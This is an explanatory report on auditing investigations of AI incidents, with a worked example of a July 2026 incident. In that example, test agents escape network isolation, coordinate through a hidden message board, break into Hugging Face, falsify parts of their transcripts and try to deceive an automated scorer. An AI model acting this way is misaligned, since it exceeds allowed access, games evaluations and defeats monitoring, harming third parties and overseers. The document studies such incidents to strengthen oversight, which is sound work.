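An auditor who works alongside an investigation can check, while the logs still exist, whether the investigators have saved them, and can speak to engineers who still remember the incident. But the auditor may become a participant. If the investigators adopt the auditor's comment on a draft theory, the regulator will later be reviewing its own suggestion. Staff also write more carefully in a chat channel they expect an official to read.

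An audit after the final report avoids this and covers a complete file. CIGIE has its reviewers look only at closed cases, preferably from the previous 12 months. But its recommended timetable takes about eight months. The reviewing office picks its team 120 days before the visit, issues a final report roughly 75 days after the visit, and hears about corrective action 45 days later. On that timetable, a team chosen on 14 March, the day the furniture retailer's records disappeared, would arrive on 12 July, three months after the last of the relevant logs had expired.

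Waiting for an investigation to close can also take years. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on five investigations overseen by the committee that handles complaints against inspectors general. The law allows 150 days, but the quickest of the five took 427 days and the slowest took 1,246.

The sensible compromise is to split the audit into two stages. Within days of an incident, the regulator asks for the preservation order, the custody log and the scope statement, without commenting on causes. The full audit follows when the developer reports. If the investigation runs past a fixed point, say 90 days, the regulator checks those three documents again. The regulator needs the power to act at short notice. The ICO normally gives at least 28 days' notice of a compulsory audit but can cut that to seven days or fewer in urgent cases, according to its *Assessment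 Notice Audit Process Manual*.

Another team at the regulator may already be investigating the incident itself. Under the ICO's manual, that team stops overlapping work before a compulsory audit, partly because the organisation may not have the staff to respond to both. In an AI incident, evidence could be lost during a pause, so only the questioning should stop, and records should still be preserved.

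### Fixing the criteria before reading the file

ISO defines a finding as the result of comparing evidence with criteria, which are requirements such as laws, contracts or the company's own procedures. It wants auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which they can hardly do if each decides what matters while reading the file. An auditor who reads the file before writing the criteria also judges with hindsight. After seeing the engineer's ticket of 12 February, anyone would think the investigators should obviously have interviewed its author, and might write a criterion that requires it.

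For each rule, the auditor writes down its source, the record that would show compliance and the record that would show a breach. The auditor also interprets any vague rules. If the developer has promised to preserve evidence "promptly", the auditor might interpret that as within 24 hours of the first credible report. The developer should see this interpretation before the audit begins, when neither side knows whom it favours. Inspectors general sign a memorandum on scope and standards with the office under review, though CIGIE doesn't let them use it to change the ratings or waive the final report. A regulator auditing a reluctant company should consult the company but shouldn't need its signature.

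The notice for a compulsory audit needs a carefully worded scope. The ICO warns its auditors that an organisation can refuse access to documents or staff that the notice leaves out, and that a notice reaching beyond the known risks is easier to appeal. Since nobody can name the records for a tracing test in advance, the notice can describe the class of record and the method of selection, for example "up to 50 log entries from February and March, which the auditor will choose".

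The audit criteria should include the developer's own promises. CIGIE generally doesn't mark down an office for breaking an internal policy if it still meets the common standards. That leniency would be a mistake with AI developers, because there are few common standards and California already holds large developers to their published frameworks.

The auditor should report anything troubling that turns up later and that no criterion covers, but without grading it. The regulator can then decide whether to publish a new rule for future audits.

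### Testing the file against the criteria

The auditor checks dates first because they are quick to check and hard to dispute, comparing the time of the first alert with the times of the preservation order, the investigators' appointment and the reports to authorities. The auditor then answers yes, no or not applicable for each criterion, citing the record that supports the answer. CIGIE's older *Individual Closed Case Review Checklist*, which reviewers completed for each closed case, works this way. Under the 2025 guidelines, the two offices discuss every "not applicable" answer before the review starts.

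The most common mistake at this stage is to accept a policy document as proof of practice. The furniture developer's incident manual may state that investigators interview everyone who has reported a related problem, but only the interview list can show whether they did. If the engineer's name isn't on the list, the investigators didn't follow the manual. CIGIE's reviewers ask about policy and practice separately, and an office that lacks a written policy but does the right thing generally passes.

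*AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's evidence standard for auditors of listed American companies, states that more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality. For example, statements from five managers that the team saved the logs are weaker evidence than one timestamped custody log.

### Tracing in both directions

According to the PCAOB, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement. An accountant who suspects that a company invented sales picks sales from the accounts and asks for the invoices. An accountant who suspects hidden debts has to start from the suppliers' bills, because checking the accounts won't reveal a bill that nobody entered. Similarly, an incident report can contain claims that the records don't support, or leave out records that matter.

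To look for unsupported claims, the auditor lists the report's factual statements and checks every one on which the conclusion depends, plus a few others chosen at random. The auditor checks each statement against the sealed log rather than the extract in the report's appendix, and reads the entries before and after the quoted one. In the furniture case, the conclusion depends on the claim that the manual recommends narrower permissions than the retailer gave. The auditor should therefore check the version of the manual that customers had on 14 March, since somebody may have added the recommendation on 20 March.

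The auditor looks for omissions by working forwards from raw records that the investigators did not select, such as tickets, alerts, complaints and the retailer's database log. The auditor might draw 30 deletions at random from the retailer's log and look for each in the developer's copy. If the copy lacked a tenth of the deletions, the chance of finding all 30 would be about 4% (0.9³⁰), so a full match is fair evidence that the copy is nearly complete.

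To trace the engineer's ticket forward, the auditor finds it in the ticket system and then looks for it in the list of sources searched, the search results, the interview notes, the drafts and the final report. If the trail ends at the first step because the investigators searched session logs and never opened the ticket system, they failed to look for the ticket but did not suppress it. If the ticket is in the second draft but missing from the third, the auditor will want to know who edited the third.

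Forward tracing is slower than backward tracing, and it produces many false alarms because any report leaves out most of what its writers read. An omission counts as a finding only if a criterion required including the record or the investigators can't give a reason for leaving it out. Even so, once the central claims have passed, an auditor short of time should probably cut the remaining backward tests first, because a developer that knows a regulator may check its quotations will take care to quote accurately.

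### Interviewing investigators and the people who raised alarms

It helps to start with the people who raised early alerts, because their answers give the auditor specific points to raise with the investigators. The auditor asks them what happened to their alerts, whether anyone from the inquiry contacted them, and whether anyone discouraged further reports. With the investigators, it works better to ask for a demonstration than to ask whether they were thorough, since they will say yes. A request such as "Show me how you found this transcript" will usually produce the search query.

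CIGIE's reviewers may question between a quarter and half of the staff in an office. They ask everyone the same questions, with follow-ups, so they can compare the answers. One of CIGIE's sample questions is whether prosecutors receive exculpatory information as well as incriminating information. An auditor of a developer could ask each investigator for the strongest evidence against the report's conclusion, since an investigator who can't name any may not have looked for it.

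Some regulators can compel people to attend interviews. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act gives the Information Commissioner this power, according to a government factsheet. Interviews under compulsion are tense. The ICO tells auditors to expect the organisation's lawyers or note-takers in the room, to write clear notes quickly because a tribunal may read them, and not to discuss the reasons for the audit with interviewees. The regulator should offer staff a separate conversation without the company's lawyer. CIGIE doesn't attribute comments to individuals, but that doesn't protect an interviewee when only one person wrote the ticket.

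If auditors find evidence that managers discouraged staff from raising safety concerns, they should handle it separately. NRC inspectors use a dedicated procedure for such evidence, which they can start only with a regional administrator's approval. The auditor of an AI developer should likewise pass the matter on, since it concerns more than one incident and the employees involved may need protection.

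### Grading the findings

In CIGIE's scheme, a "no" on the checklist is generally an observation. It becomes a finding if there is more than a remote possibility that the office's quality controls failed or would fail. A deficiency is a material failure to meet a mandatory standard, and one is generally enough for an overall rating of non-compliant. The reviewers must name the standard and support the deficiency with clear and convincing evidence.

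The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, a template for its audits of AI systems, has a table in which each row gives a control, how the organisation falls short of it, a recommendation and a priority from low to urgent. The ICO also rates each area of the audit on a four-step scale from high to very limited assurance. When auditing a single investigation, it is better to grade each criterion, because an overall score can hide weaknesses on individual criteria.

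Four labels are enough to rate each criterion. The criterion is met, or the breach is minor (it left the evidence and the reasoning intact), significant (it left a conclusion with less support than the report claims) or serious (it left a main conclusion without adequate support). The auditor rates a breach by how much it damaged the investigation, not by how much harm the incident caused, so an excellent investigation of a disaster can pass.

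For the worked sheet, we assume that the furniture developer has signed the Code of Practice, that the deletions count as a serious incident under it, and that the developer's published framework contains the promises in the first three rows.

| Criterion | Evidence seen | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: suspend log deletion at the first credible report of harm | Retailer's complaint, 14 March; preservation order, 17 March; 30-day retention setting | The order came three days late. Logs for 13 and 14 February expired in the interval | Significant |
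| Framework: appoint investigators from outside the team that built the agent | Appointment letter; organisation chart for March; interviews with all three investigators | All three came from the security team and had never worked on the agent | Met |
| Framework: interview staff who reported related problems | Ticket of 12 February; interview list; auditor's interview with the engineer | Nobody contacted the engineer | Serious |
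| Code: describe the chain of events | Six statements, traced to the sealed logs and the retailer's database log | Five match. The report puts the first deletion at 22:14, but both logs show 21:52 | Minor |
| Code: describe the factors behind the outputs, including inputs and failed safeguards | Final report; list of explanations considered; cited transcript | The report names only the permissions. No record shows that anyone tested why the agent treated "merge" as "delete" | Serious |
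| Code: include near misses that the company can reasonably connect | Search query; its eleven results; ticket of 12 February | The query returned only failed deletions, so the statement that there was "no similar case" lacks support | Serious |
| Code: record missing information | Final report; retention setting | The report does not mention the expired February logs | Significant |
| No published rule | Scope statement, 16 March; second customer's complaint, 18 March; amended scope, 20 March | The amendment limits the inquiry to one retailer and gives no reason | Not graded |

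The auditor can complete the sheet without assuming the model was at fault, but grading the findings takes some judgment. The wrong time is minor because nothing else in the timeline depends on it. If an alert had gone off at 22:00, the same error would have made the alert look unrelated to the deletions, and the auditor would have to grade the error higher. The last row may be the most troubling fact in the file, but the auditor can't call it a breach.

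### Ordering a remedy and fixing a date

The developer should see a draft and correct errors of fact. The ICO has auditors cite the document and section behind each failing, or say that it came from an interview, which leaves less to dispute. It changes a draft only if the organisation supplies evidence, and explains any refusal to make a change. CIGIE prints the reviewed office's full written response in the final report. Auditors should not discuss what the regulator might do until it has decided. The ICO warns that a careless remark at a closing meeting could create a "legitimate expectation", which a company might use to challenge later enforcement in court.

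The remedy should fit the defect. The developer should correct a wrong time, hold any missing interview, and replace a useless query with a better one, run on all the logs that survive. For the expired logs, it can only qualify its conclusion and change its retention settings. If several serious findings point to the same investigators, the regulator can ask for a new team. Some regulators can't order a second inquiry. The AI Office can at least send a follow-up request asking what the engineer said and what the new query found. A developer that had neither interviewed the engineer nor run the query would have to admit it or risk a fine for a false answer.

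After a compulsory audit, the ICO chooses between ordinary follow-up for minor breaches, a monitored voluntary agreement, and enforcement. It offers the voluntary agreement only to an organisation that accepts every recommendation, and keeps the right to enforce if progress stalls. In the furniture case, a monitored agreement would be reasonable if the developer admits the gaps. If the developer refuses to reopen the inquiry, or reopens it and repeats the same omissions, the regulator would have reason to consider escalation.

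Every remedy needs a completion date and a test of whether it worked. The NRC inspects a plant's completed corrective actions straight away and schedules a later inspection of the rest based on their planned completion dates. It also looks for a measure of success. "Improve monitoring" has no such measure, but "block any deletion of more than 50 records until a person approves it" can be tried on a test system. The ICO returns after about six months, which is too long for any step that relies on logs kept for only 30 days. The furniture developer might therefore get two weeks to run the new search, six weeks for a revised report and six months for tests of the repaired agent.

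### Who can do the work

The regulator's own staff are the natural choice for serious cases, because they can use its legal powers and have no fee at stake. They still need to be independent of the developer. CIGIE says that reviewers should not have worked for the reviewed office in the past three years, or five if they were senior there. It also bars an office from reviewing the one that last reviewed it, except in unusual circumstances. A strict five-year rule for AI would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. One solution is ISO's distinction between auditors and technical experts, who supply knowledge to the team without acting as auditors. A former employee of the developer could explain its logging system as a technical expert, while someone else grades the findings.

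Accredited private firms could cover the routine cases. They mainly need financial independence, so a firm should not have advised the developer on the incident, sold it other services recently, or depend on it for the next contract. Stein and colleagues suggest that someone other than the client appoint the auditor from a pool of firms, based on expertise. They also divide an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging evidence. A regulator could write the criteria, have a firm run the tests and grade the results itself. The UK government factsheet describes another arrangement, in which the Information Commissioner can require an organisation to commission and pay for a report. The report's value will depend a good deal on who picks its author. CIGIE forbids contracting out its reviews because it considers the work inherently governmental.

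A developer's internal auditors can examine investigations that no regulator has heard of. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a function that reports to the board, which gives it some distance from the managers whose work it checks. They compare an in-house team, an outside provider, and a mix in which a chief audit executive on staff brings in specialists. Outside providers look more independent, but using them exposes more secrets. At a minimum, internal auditors should have played no part in the incident response and should not receive bonuses that depend on the product. Even then they remain employees, so the regulator should use their work only as a guide to where to look. CIGIE similarly lets reviewers consider an office's self-inspections but not base a rating on them alone.

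Competence matters as much as independence. In the sampling example, raising an auditor's recognition rate from a half to nearly one has about the same effect as doubling the sample. A team needs at least one person who has run an investigation and one who can rerun a database query and notice what the query leaves out. CIGIE requires the team leader to have completed its training within the past two years, and lets an office without forensic staff borrow them from another office. A regulator can measure the recognition rate by planting known faults in an old file and counting how many its auditors find, or by giving the same file to two auditors who don't confer and comparing their sheets.

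### Other mistakes auditors make

Auditors should draw the sample at random on their own computer, from a complete list of investigations that they have checked against incident numbers for gaps. They often let the company choose the sample instead, for example by accepting three "representative" files and a list of available staff from a liaison officer because it saves a week.

Another error is to treat a late correction as if it had been made on time. CIGIE looks favourably on corrections an office makes during the review, which is fair for a missing signature. But if the furniture developer interviews its engineer the day after the auditor asks about her, she will have read the final report and will know what the company believes. The auditor should welcome the interview, but leave the original breach on the sheet and note the date of the interview.

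Some auditors become so interested in the incident that they start trying to solve it. The sheet helps prevent this because it has no column for theories about the model.

The last error occurs after the audit, when a reader takes a clean report as proof that the investigation was sound. The ICO's template includes a disclaimer that the report covers only matters that came to the auditors' attention. The regulator should state alongside its findings how many records the auditor traced, how the auditor chose them, and which criteria the auditor could not test.

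## A worked example: the investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests of how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. METR, whose staff examined the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research, counted roughly 700 agents that took part. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

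No regulator has published a process audit of OpenAI's investigation, and by early December the AI Office had only sent requests for information. OpenAI and METR both published long accounts on 26 August, which an outsider can compare with the criteria an auditor would use. A published report is only one item in an investigation file, so for several criteria the public documents aren't enough to judge whether the investigation met them.

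### The dates in OpenAI's account

OpenAI dates the first warning signs to the spring. The table sets out its account and the records an auditor would need to test it.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's account | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server. Late in the month an internal team noticed this, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The team's notes, and who received them |
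| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The ticket, its severity grade and the response plan then in force |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and kept its storage | Whether the responders had read the ticket of 27 June |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | Who approved this, and what they knew |
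| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed an intrusion the day before, to ask as a customer whether its own data was safe | Whether anyone compared the intrusion with the events of 5 July |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the intrusion | Timed messages between the two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly | Drafts of the announcement |

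The alert of 27 June deserves the most attention. By OpenAI's account, the responders worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. The agents were running in ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The advice to let the run continue may have been reasonable, since anyone running a hacking test expects some suspicious traffic. A process auditor would leave that question open and ask whether the response plan allowed on-call staff to make the decision alone, and where the ticket went next.

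OpenAI's description of 5 July gives a reason to follow that ticket. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board or its significance at the time. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen messages in late May. Both accounts can be true if neither observation reached the leaders, in which case the auditor should be able to find where the information stopped by tracing it from the ticket to the decision to resume on 7 July.

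The technical report ends with a table of more than 60 timed events, starting on 20 April, that omits the alert of 27 June. The timeline in the shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), omits it too. The longer table's heading refers to "technical events", which might explain leaving out a staff decision, but the table does include the incident that responders opened on 5 July. The main text describes the alert, so this isn't concealment, but a reader who relied on either timeline would miss the earliest recorded decision to let the agents carry on.

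The summary also lists the rebuilding of the server under 8 July, but according to the technical report, the new server was online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, so if the summary's date were right, OpenAI would have restarted them before it finished the repair.

Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI lists the fixes it made before the restart but not who approved the restart or how staff tested the fixes. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed on 6 July, though OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its own staff made them.

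OpenAI acknowledges that its account of what staff knew and decided between late May and 7 July is incomplete. It limits the report to technical lessons and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the 38-page report gives this subject a few paragraphs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Outside counsel retained CrowdStrike and the other technical experts, so the experts' notes may be privileged. OpenAI writes that its outside advisers helped validate "key findings" but doesn't say which findings they checked or mention any they disputed. A regulator could ask for a list of the findings they checked without asking for counsel's legal advice.

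### What METR could examine

METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of the outside review on 29 July. OpenAI set the review period. It chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. This period is sensible for a study of the attack, but it excludes the messages in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later, so its review also has little on the days around the June alert.

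The review's seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. The first six closely follow a list that METR had published before the review, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was relevant because OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But the answer also shifts part of the blame from the model to the test.

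METR's earlier list included three topics that the review left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI itself did examine training, and reported that agents cheated and probed their surroundings more often as some training runs progressed. It would probably not have published that finding if it had wanted to blame only the benchmark.

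None of the seven questions concerned a decision by OpenAI's staff. METR and OpenAI also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's investigation from the review, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's findings are therefore evidence about the agents, but they don't show that OpenAI investigated well.

### How the evidence grew

OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the reviewers back twice.

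| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | What METR concluded about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | By searching for indicators of steps in the intrusion | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping | By a single search for agents that had used the main message board | The agents in this set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity |

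METR found by forward tracing that the first set was incomplete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15. It could match only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity.

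OpenAI deserves credit for collecting the larger data set and giving METR enough computing capacity to analyse it in two days. METR had already offered to publish with the smaller set, provided it could describe the limitation, and OpenAI had at first accepted because assembling more data would take time.

During the third visit METR repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to an agent in the set. (The breakdown in its appendix adds up to 101, so METR may have counted one message twice.) If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, at least 99 of 100 sampled messages would be theirs about 4% of the time, so METR's estimate is reasonable. But the estimate depends on AI agents having matched the messages correctly.

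METR substantially revised its findings. It could now tell which agents had read which messages, work out the order of the collective projects, and see that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Some of the improvement came from extra time and better searches, since an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that it could not rule out deliberate deception, and found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR did not have time to read much of the output from three of its twelve main searches. It also no longer remembers some searches from the first visit, which a process auditor would criticise.

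The reviewers could not question the research model either. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access to it. This limited what METR could learn about causes, but in a process audit it counts in OpenAI's favour, as long as an intact copy exists.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' written reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the research model. METR marked that cut in the text, as it had promised to do for important cuts.

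OpenAI's feedback covered more than confidentiality, and METR revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR explains that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It writes that these concerns affected some of its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions.

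METR's admission that it softened some sentences makes the report more credible, because few reviewers would admit this, but also less credible, because a reader can't tell which sentences it softened. An auditor could find out by comparing the six versions METR sent OpenAI between 1 and 21 August, and could see which changes followed new data and which followed only a request.

### Where the two accounts disagree

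OpenAI's technical report states that agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found false command outputs in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. It describes these as small, obvious tests and believes it may have missed some. The two findings are compatible if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one OpenAI gave METR. An auditor could check this by comparing ten of the 96 transcripts with the monitor's copies.

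The accounts also differ on the agents' motives. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. In METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood Research saying much the same. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, comes closer to this view, describing agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer.

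The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers more carefully would help against agents that are looking for them, but not against agents that already have them and want to deceive the scorer. An auditor would establish when OpenAI received METR's finding and whether anyone recorded a reason for leaving it out of the technical report, without choosing between the two explanations.

Hugging Face holds a record that OpenAI could not have edited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. An auditor could pick 30 of these at random and look for each in OpenAI's logs, as with the furniture retailer's deletions.

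### The critics and what they asked for

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to the choice of reviewers and their access. "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that members of the House asked for internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them a week later. Casar's objection is fair, though METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models and was open about the limits of its work.

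On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with 16 questions for OpenAI. He cited METR's report as evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and continued testing, a decision he called "reckless". MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware. OpenAI's own paragraph on the alert of 27 June is better evidence for Hawley's claim. Hawley also complained that the reviewers could not query the main model and that OpenAI had removed important details about it. Those complaints concern the causes of the attack more than the conduct of the investigation.

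Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, along with any code and the agents' real messages. The summary quotes several messages, and METR outlines the instructions, but neither gives the full prompt. An auditor would need it to check OpenAI's statement that the agents went beyond their task.

State officials have used stronger powers. According to CyberScoop, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more detail, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted letters. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during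 testing, but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

### The verdicts

The first five criteria below come from commitments OpenAI made by signing the Code of Practice. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act itself applies to models in testing. The Code concerns reports to the AI Office, which may contain more than the public versions. The other criteria come from research misconduct rules, nuclear inspection and good practice in handling evidence. They don't bind OpenAI, so "not met" in those rows doesn't mean it broke a rule.

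| Criterion | Basis | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the chain of events | Code | Dated account from April to late July | Met |
| Describe the factors behind the outputs, including failed safeguards | Code | Unsolvable tasks, very long runs, habits learned in training, weak network controls; no exact prompt | Met |
| Include connected near misses | Code | May messages, June alert and July compromise all appear | Met |
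| Record missing information | Code | METR describes gaps in most of the transcripts; OpenAI's report doesn't mention them | Not met |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | Code | Officials said that OpenAI briefed the Commission before going public, but the exact date is not public | Cannot be told |
| Preserve evidence promptly | ORI, NRC | OpenAI kept the server's storage on 5 July and copied the message board on 20 July; no custody log | Cannot be told |
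| Follow every significant lead, including staff decisions | ORI | OpenAI left its own response to a separate review | Not met by 26 August |
| Explain how investigators selected evidence | Good practice | METR explains its selection; OpenAI gives no queries for its own review of millions of runs | Not met by OpenAI |
| Use investigators without conflicts of interest | ORI | OpenAI does not identify its investigators or their earlier roles | Cannot be told |
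| Interview people who raised early warnings | ORI | METR spoke to nine researchers, mainly about the agents and the data; OpenAI published no interview list | Cannot be told |
| Give reasons for rejecting other explanations | NRC | OpenAI lists the factors it accepts and none that it rejected | Not met |
| Look for the same fault elsewhere | NRC | OpenAI searched past training and test runs; California alleges many undisclosed incidents | Cannot be told |
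| Give corrective actions a date and a measure of success | NRC | Some time limits for responding to alerts; no completion dates | Not met |

Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it became aware of a serious breach. If that was 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, a briefing before the announcement on 21 July was early enough. If the administrator-level compromise it found on 5 July already counted, OpenAI would have had to report by 10 July. The Code leaves the first judgment on severity to the company, so an auditor would need to know what severity grade responders gave the incident on 5 July and why.

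The verdict on staff decisions could change if OpenAI completes its separate review of them and lets a regulator see it. An outsider can't tell whether the delay reflects care or reluctance. OpenAI may have separated that review so it could publish urgent security lessons first, which would be a good reason. But the separation also kept the questions most likely to embarrass its managers out of both reports published in August.

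Corrective action is the easiest criterion to test after the event. In August OpenAI wrote that staff who received a severe alert were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, an auditor would need the alert's severity grade and the times at which staff received it and stopped the run to check whether OpenAI followed the procedure it had announced less than a month earlier.

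## How a biased investigation can pass a process audit

Investigative bias is a systematic skew in what investigators look for, keep or conclude. Some of it is deliberate, and some arises because investigators began with a theory, ran short of time or knew what their employer hoped to hear. A biased choice often leaves evidence in the investigation file, such as a search query, a date or a deleted paragraph, which an auditor who knows where to look can find. If it leaves no evidence, the file may meet every audit criterion even though the conclusion is wrong.

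### How much internal investigators miss

English hospitals investigate complaints about their own care, and dissatisfied patients can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. In 2015 the ombudsman's staff reviewed 150 complaints about serious avoidable harm or death that they had investigated the year before, and answered a list of questions about each hospital's inquiry. *A review into the quality of NHS complaints investigations* reports that 40% of the hospitals' inquiries were inadequate for finding out what had happened. The hospitals had found failings linked to avoidable harm in 14 cases and the ombudsman in 52, so the hospitals had missed 73% of the cases with failings.

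The figures probably overstate the problem across all hospital inquiries. A hospital that admits its mistake gives the family less reason to complain further, so the sample leans towards poor inquiries. The staff who marked the inquiries could also see what their own office had later found.

According to an annex to the review, the hospitals had obtained written statements in 56% of cases, interviewed key staff in 38% and commissioned an independent clinical review in 52%. The ombudsman found no significant difference between adequate and inadequate inquiries in how often hospitals took these steps. With about 60 inquiries in one group and 90 in the other, a gap would have to reach roughly 16 percentage points to count as significant, so the steps may still help a little. But an auditor who only checked whether hospitals had taken them would have struggled to tell adequate inquiries from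 inadequate ones.

A process audit can catch the most obvious failures. After errors in a blood transfusion left a newborn baby with permanent brain damage, a close colleague of the paediatrician in charge carried out the hospital's investigation. The colleague read the notes but did not interview the clinical staff or ask them for statements. An auditor with a rule on conflicts of interest and a list of interviewees would have found both problems within minutes.

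### A scope drawn too narrowly

When the furniture developer narrowed its inquiry to one retailer, the amended scope statement showed the change. If it had chosen one retailer on the first day, the file would contain no amendment to question. To notice the narrow scope, the auditor would have to compare the scope statement with the tickets, complaints and alerts the company already had when someone signed it. OpenAI's dates for the METR review left out the agents' messages in May, and outsiders could see this only because OpenAI had disclosed those messages.

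A low severity grade can narrow an inquiry even if no scope statement limits it. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman judged that 28 of the 150 complaints called for the fuller inquiry that hospitals reserve for serious incidents, but hospitals had carried one out in only eight. Among the other 20, nine inquiries lacked interviews with key staff, nine lacked written statements and four lacked a clinical review. An auditor can look for this fault by regrading a random sample of incidents graded minor against the developer's own severity criteria, without reinvestigating them.

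Manuals and forms also limit investigations, and investigators may not notice. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined the assumptions about how accidents happen in eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used complex linear models, in which several factors combine along chains of cause and effect. The manuals generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model it started from. They studied manuals and did not measure how many causes real investigators missed, so their work supports a warning about this risk more than an estimate of its size.

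Suppose the furniture developer's incident form has boxes for the prompt, the permissions and the safeguard that failed. Staff will fill in those boxes, and nobody will record that a manager closed a ticket in February, because the form has no place for it. The auditor should ask for the blank form along with the scope statement, and then read ten or twenty completed forms from other incidents. If none of them includes a cause outside the boxes, the form may be limiting which causes investigators find.

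### Evidence chosen to fit an early theory

Investigators need a working theory to know where to look, but the theory also affects how they interpret what they find. MacLean's doctoral thesis in psychology, *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (2010), used a mock accident inquiry to test how far background knowledge can sway people. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) later published the research as *Investigating Industrial Investigation*.

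Participants investigated a story in which a worker is inflating a truck tyre when it explodes and injures a bystander. Before reading it, they did what looked like a warm-up exercise, which included two safety reports, one on a worker and one on a tyre. For half the participants, the worker had an unsafe record and the report on the tyre was neutral. For the other half, the reverse was true. Participants also had to make up an explanation that blamed whichever had the bad record. They then read a summary of the accident and divided 100% of the blame between the worker, the tyre and other factors. Next they read two new pieces of evidence and divided the blame again. MacLean had chosen one piece that pointed mainly to the worker and one that pointed mainly to the tyre. In a trial run, readers of the first gave the worker 74% of the blame on average, and readers of the second gave the tyre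 73%.

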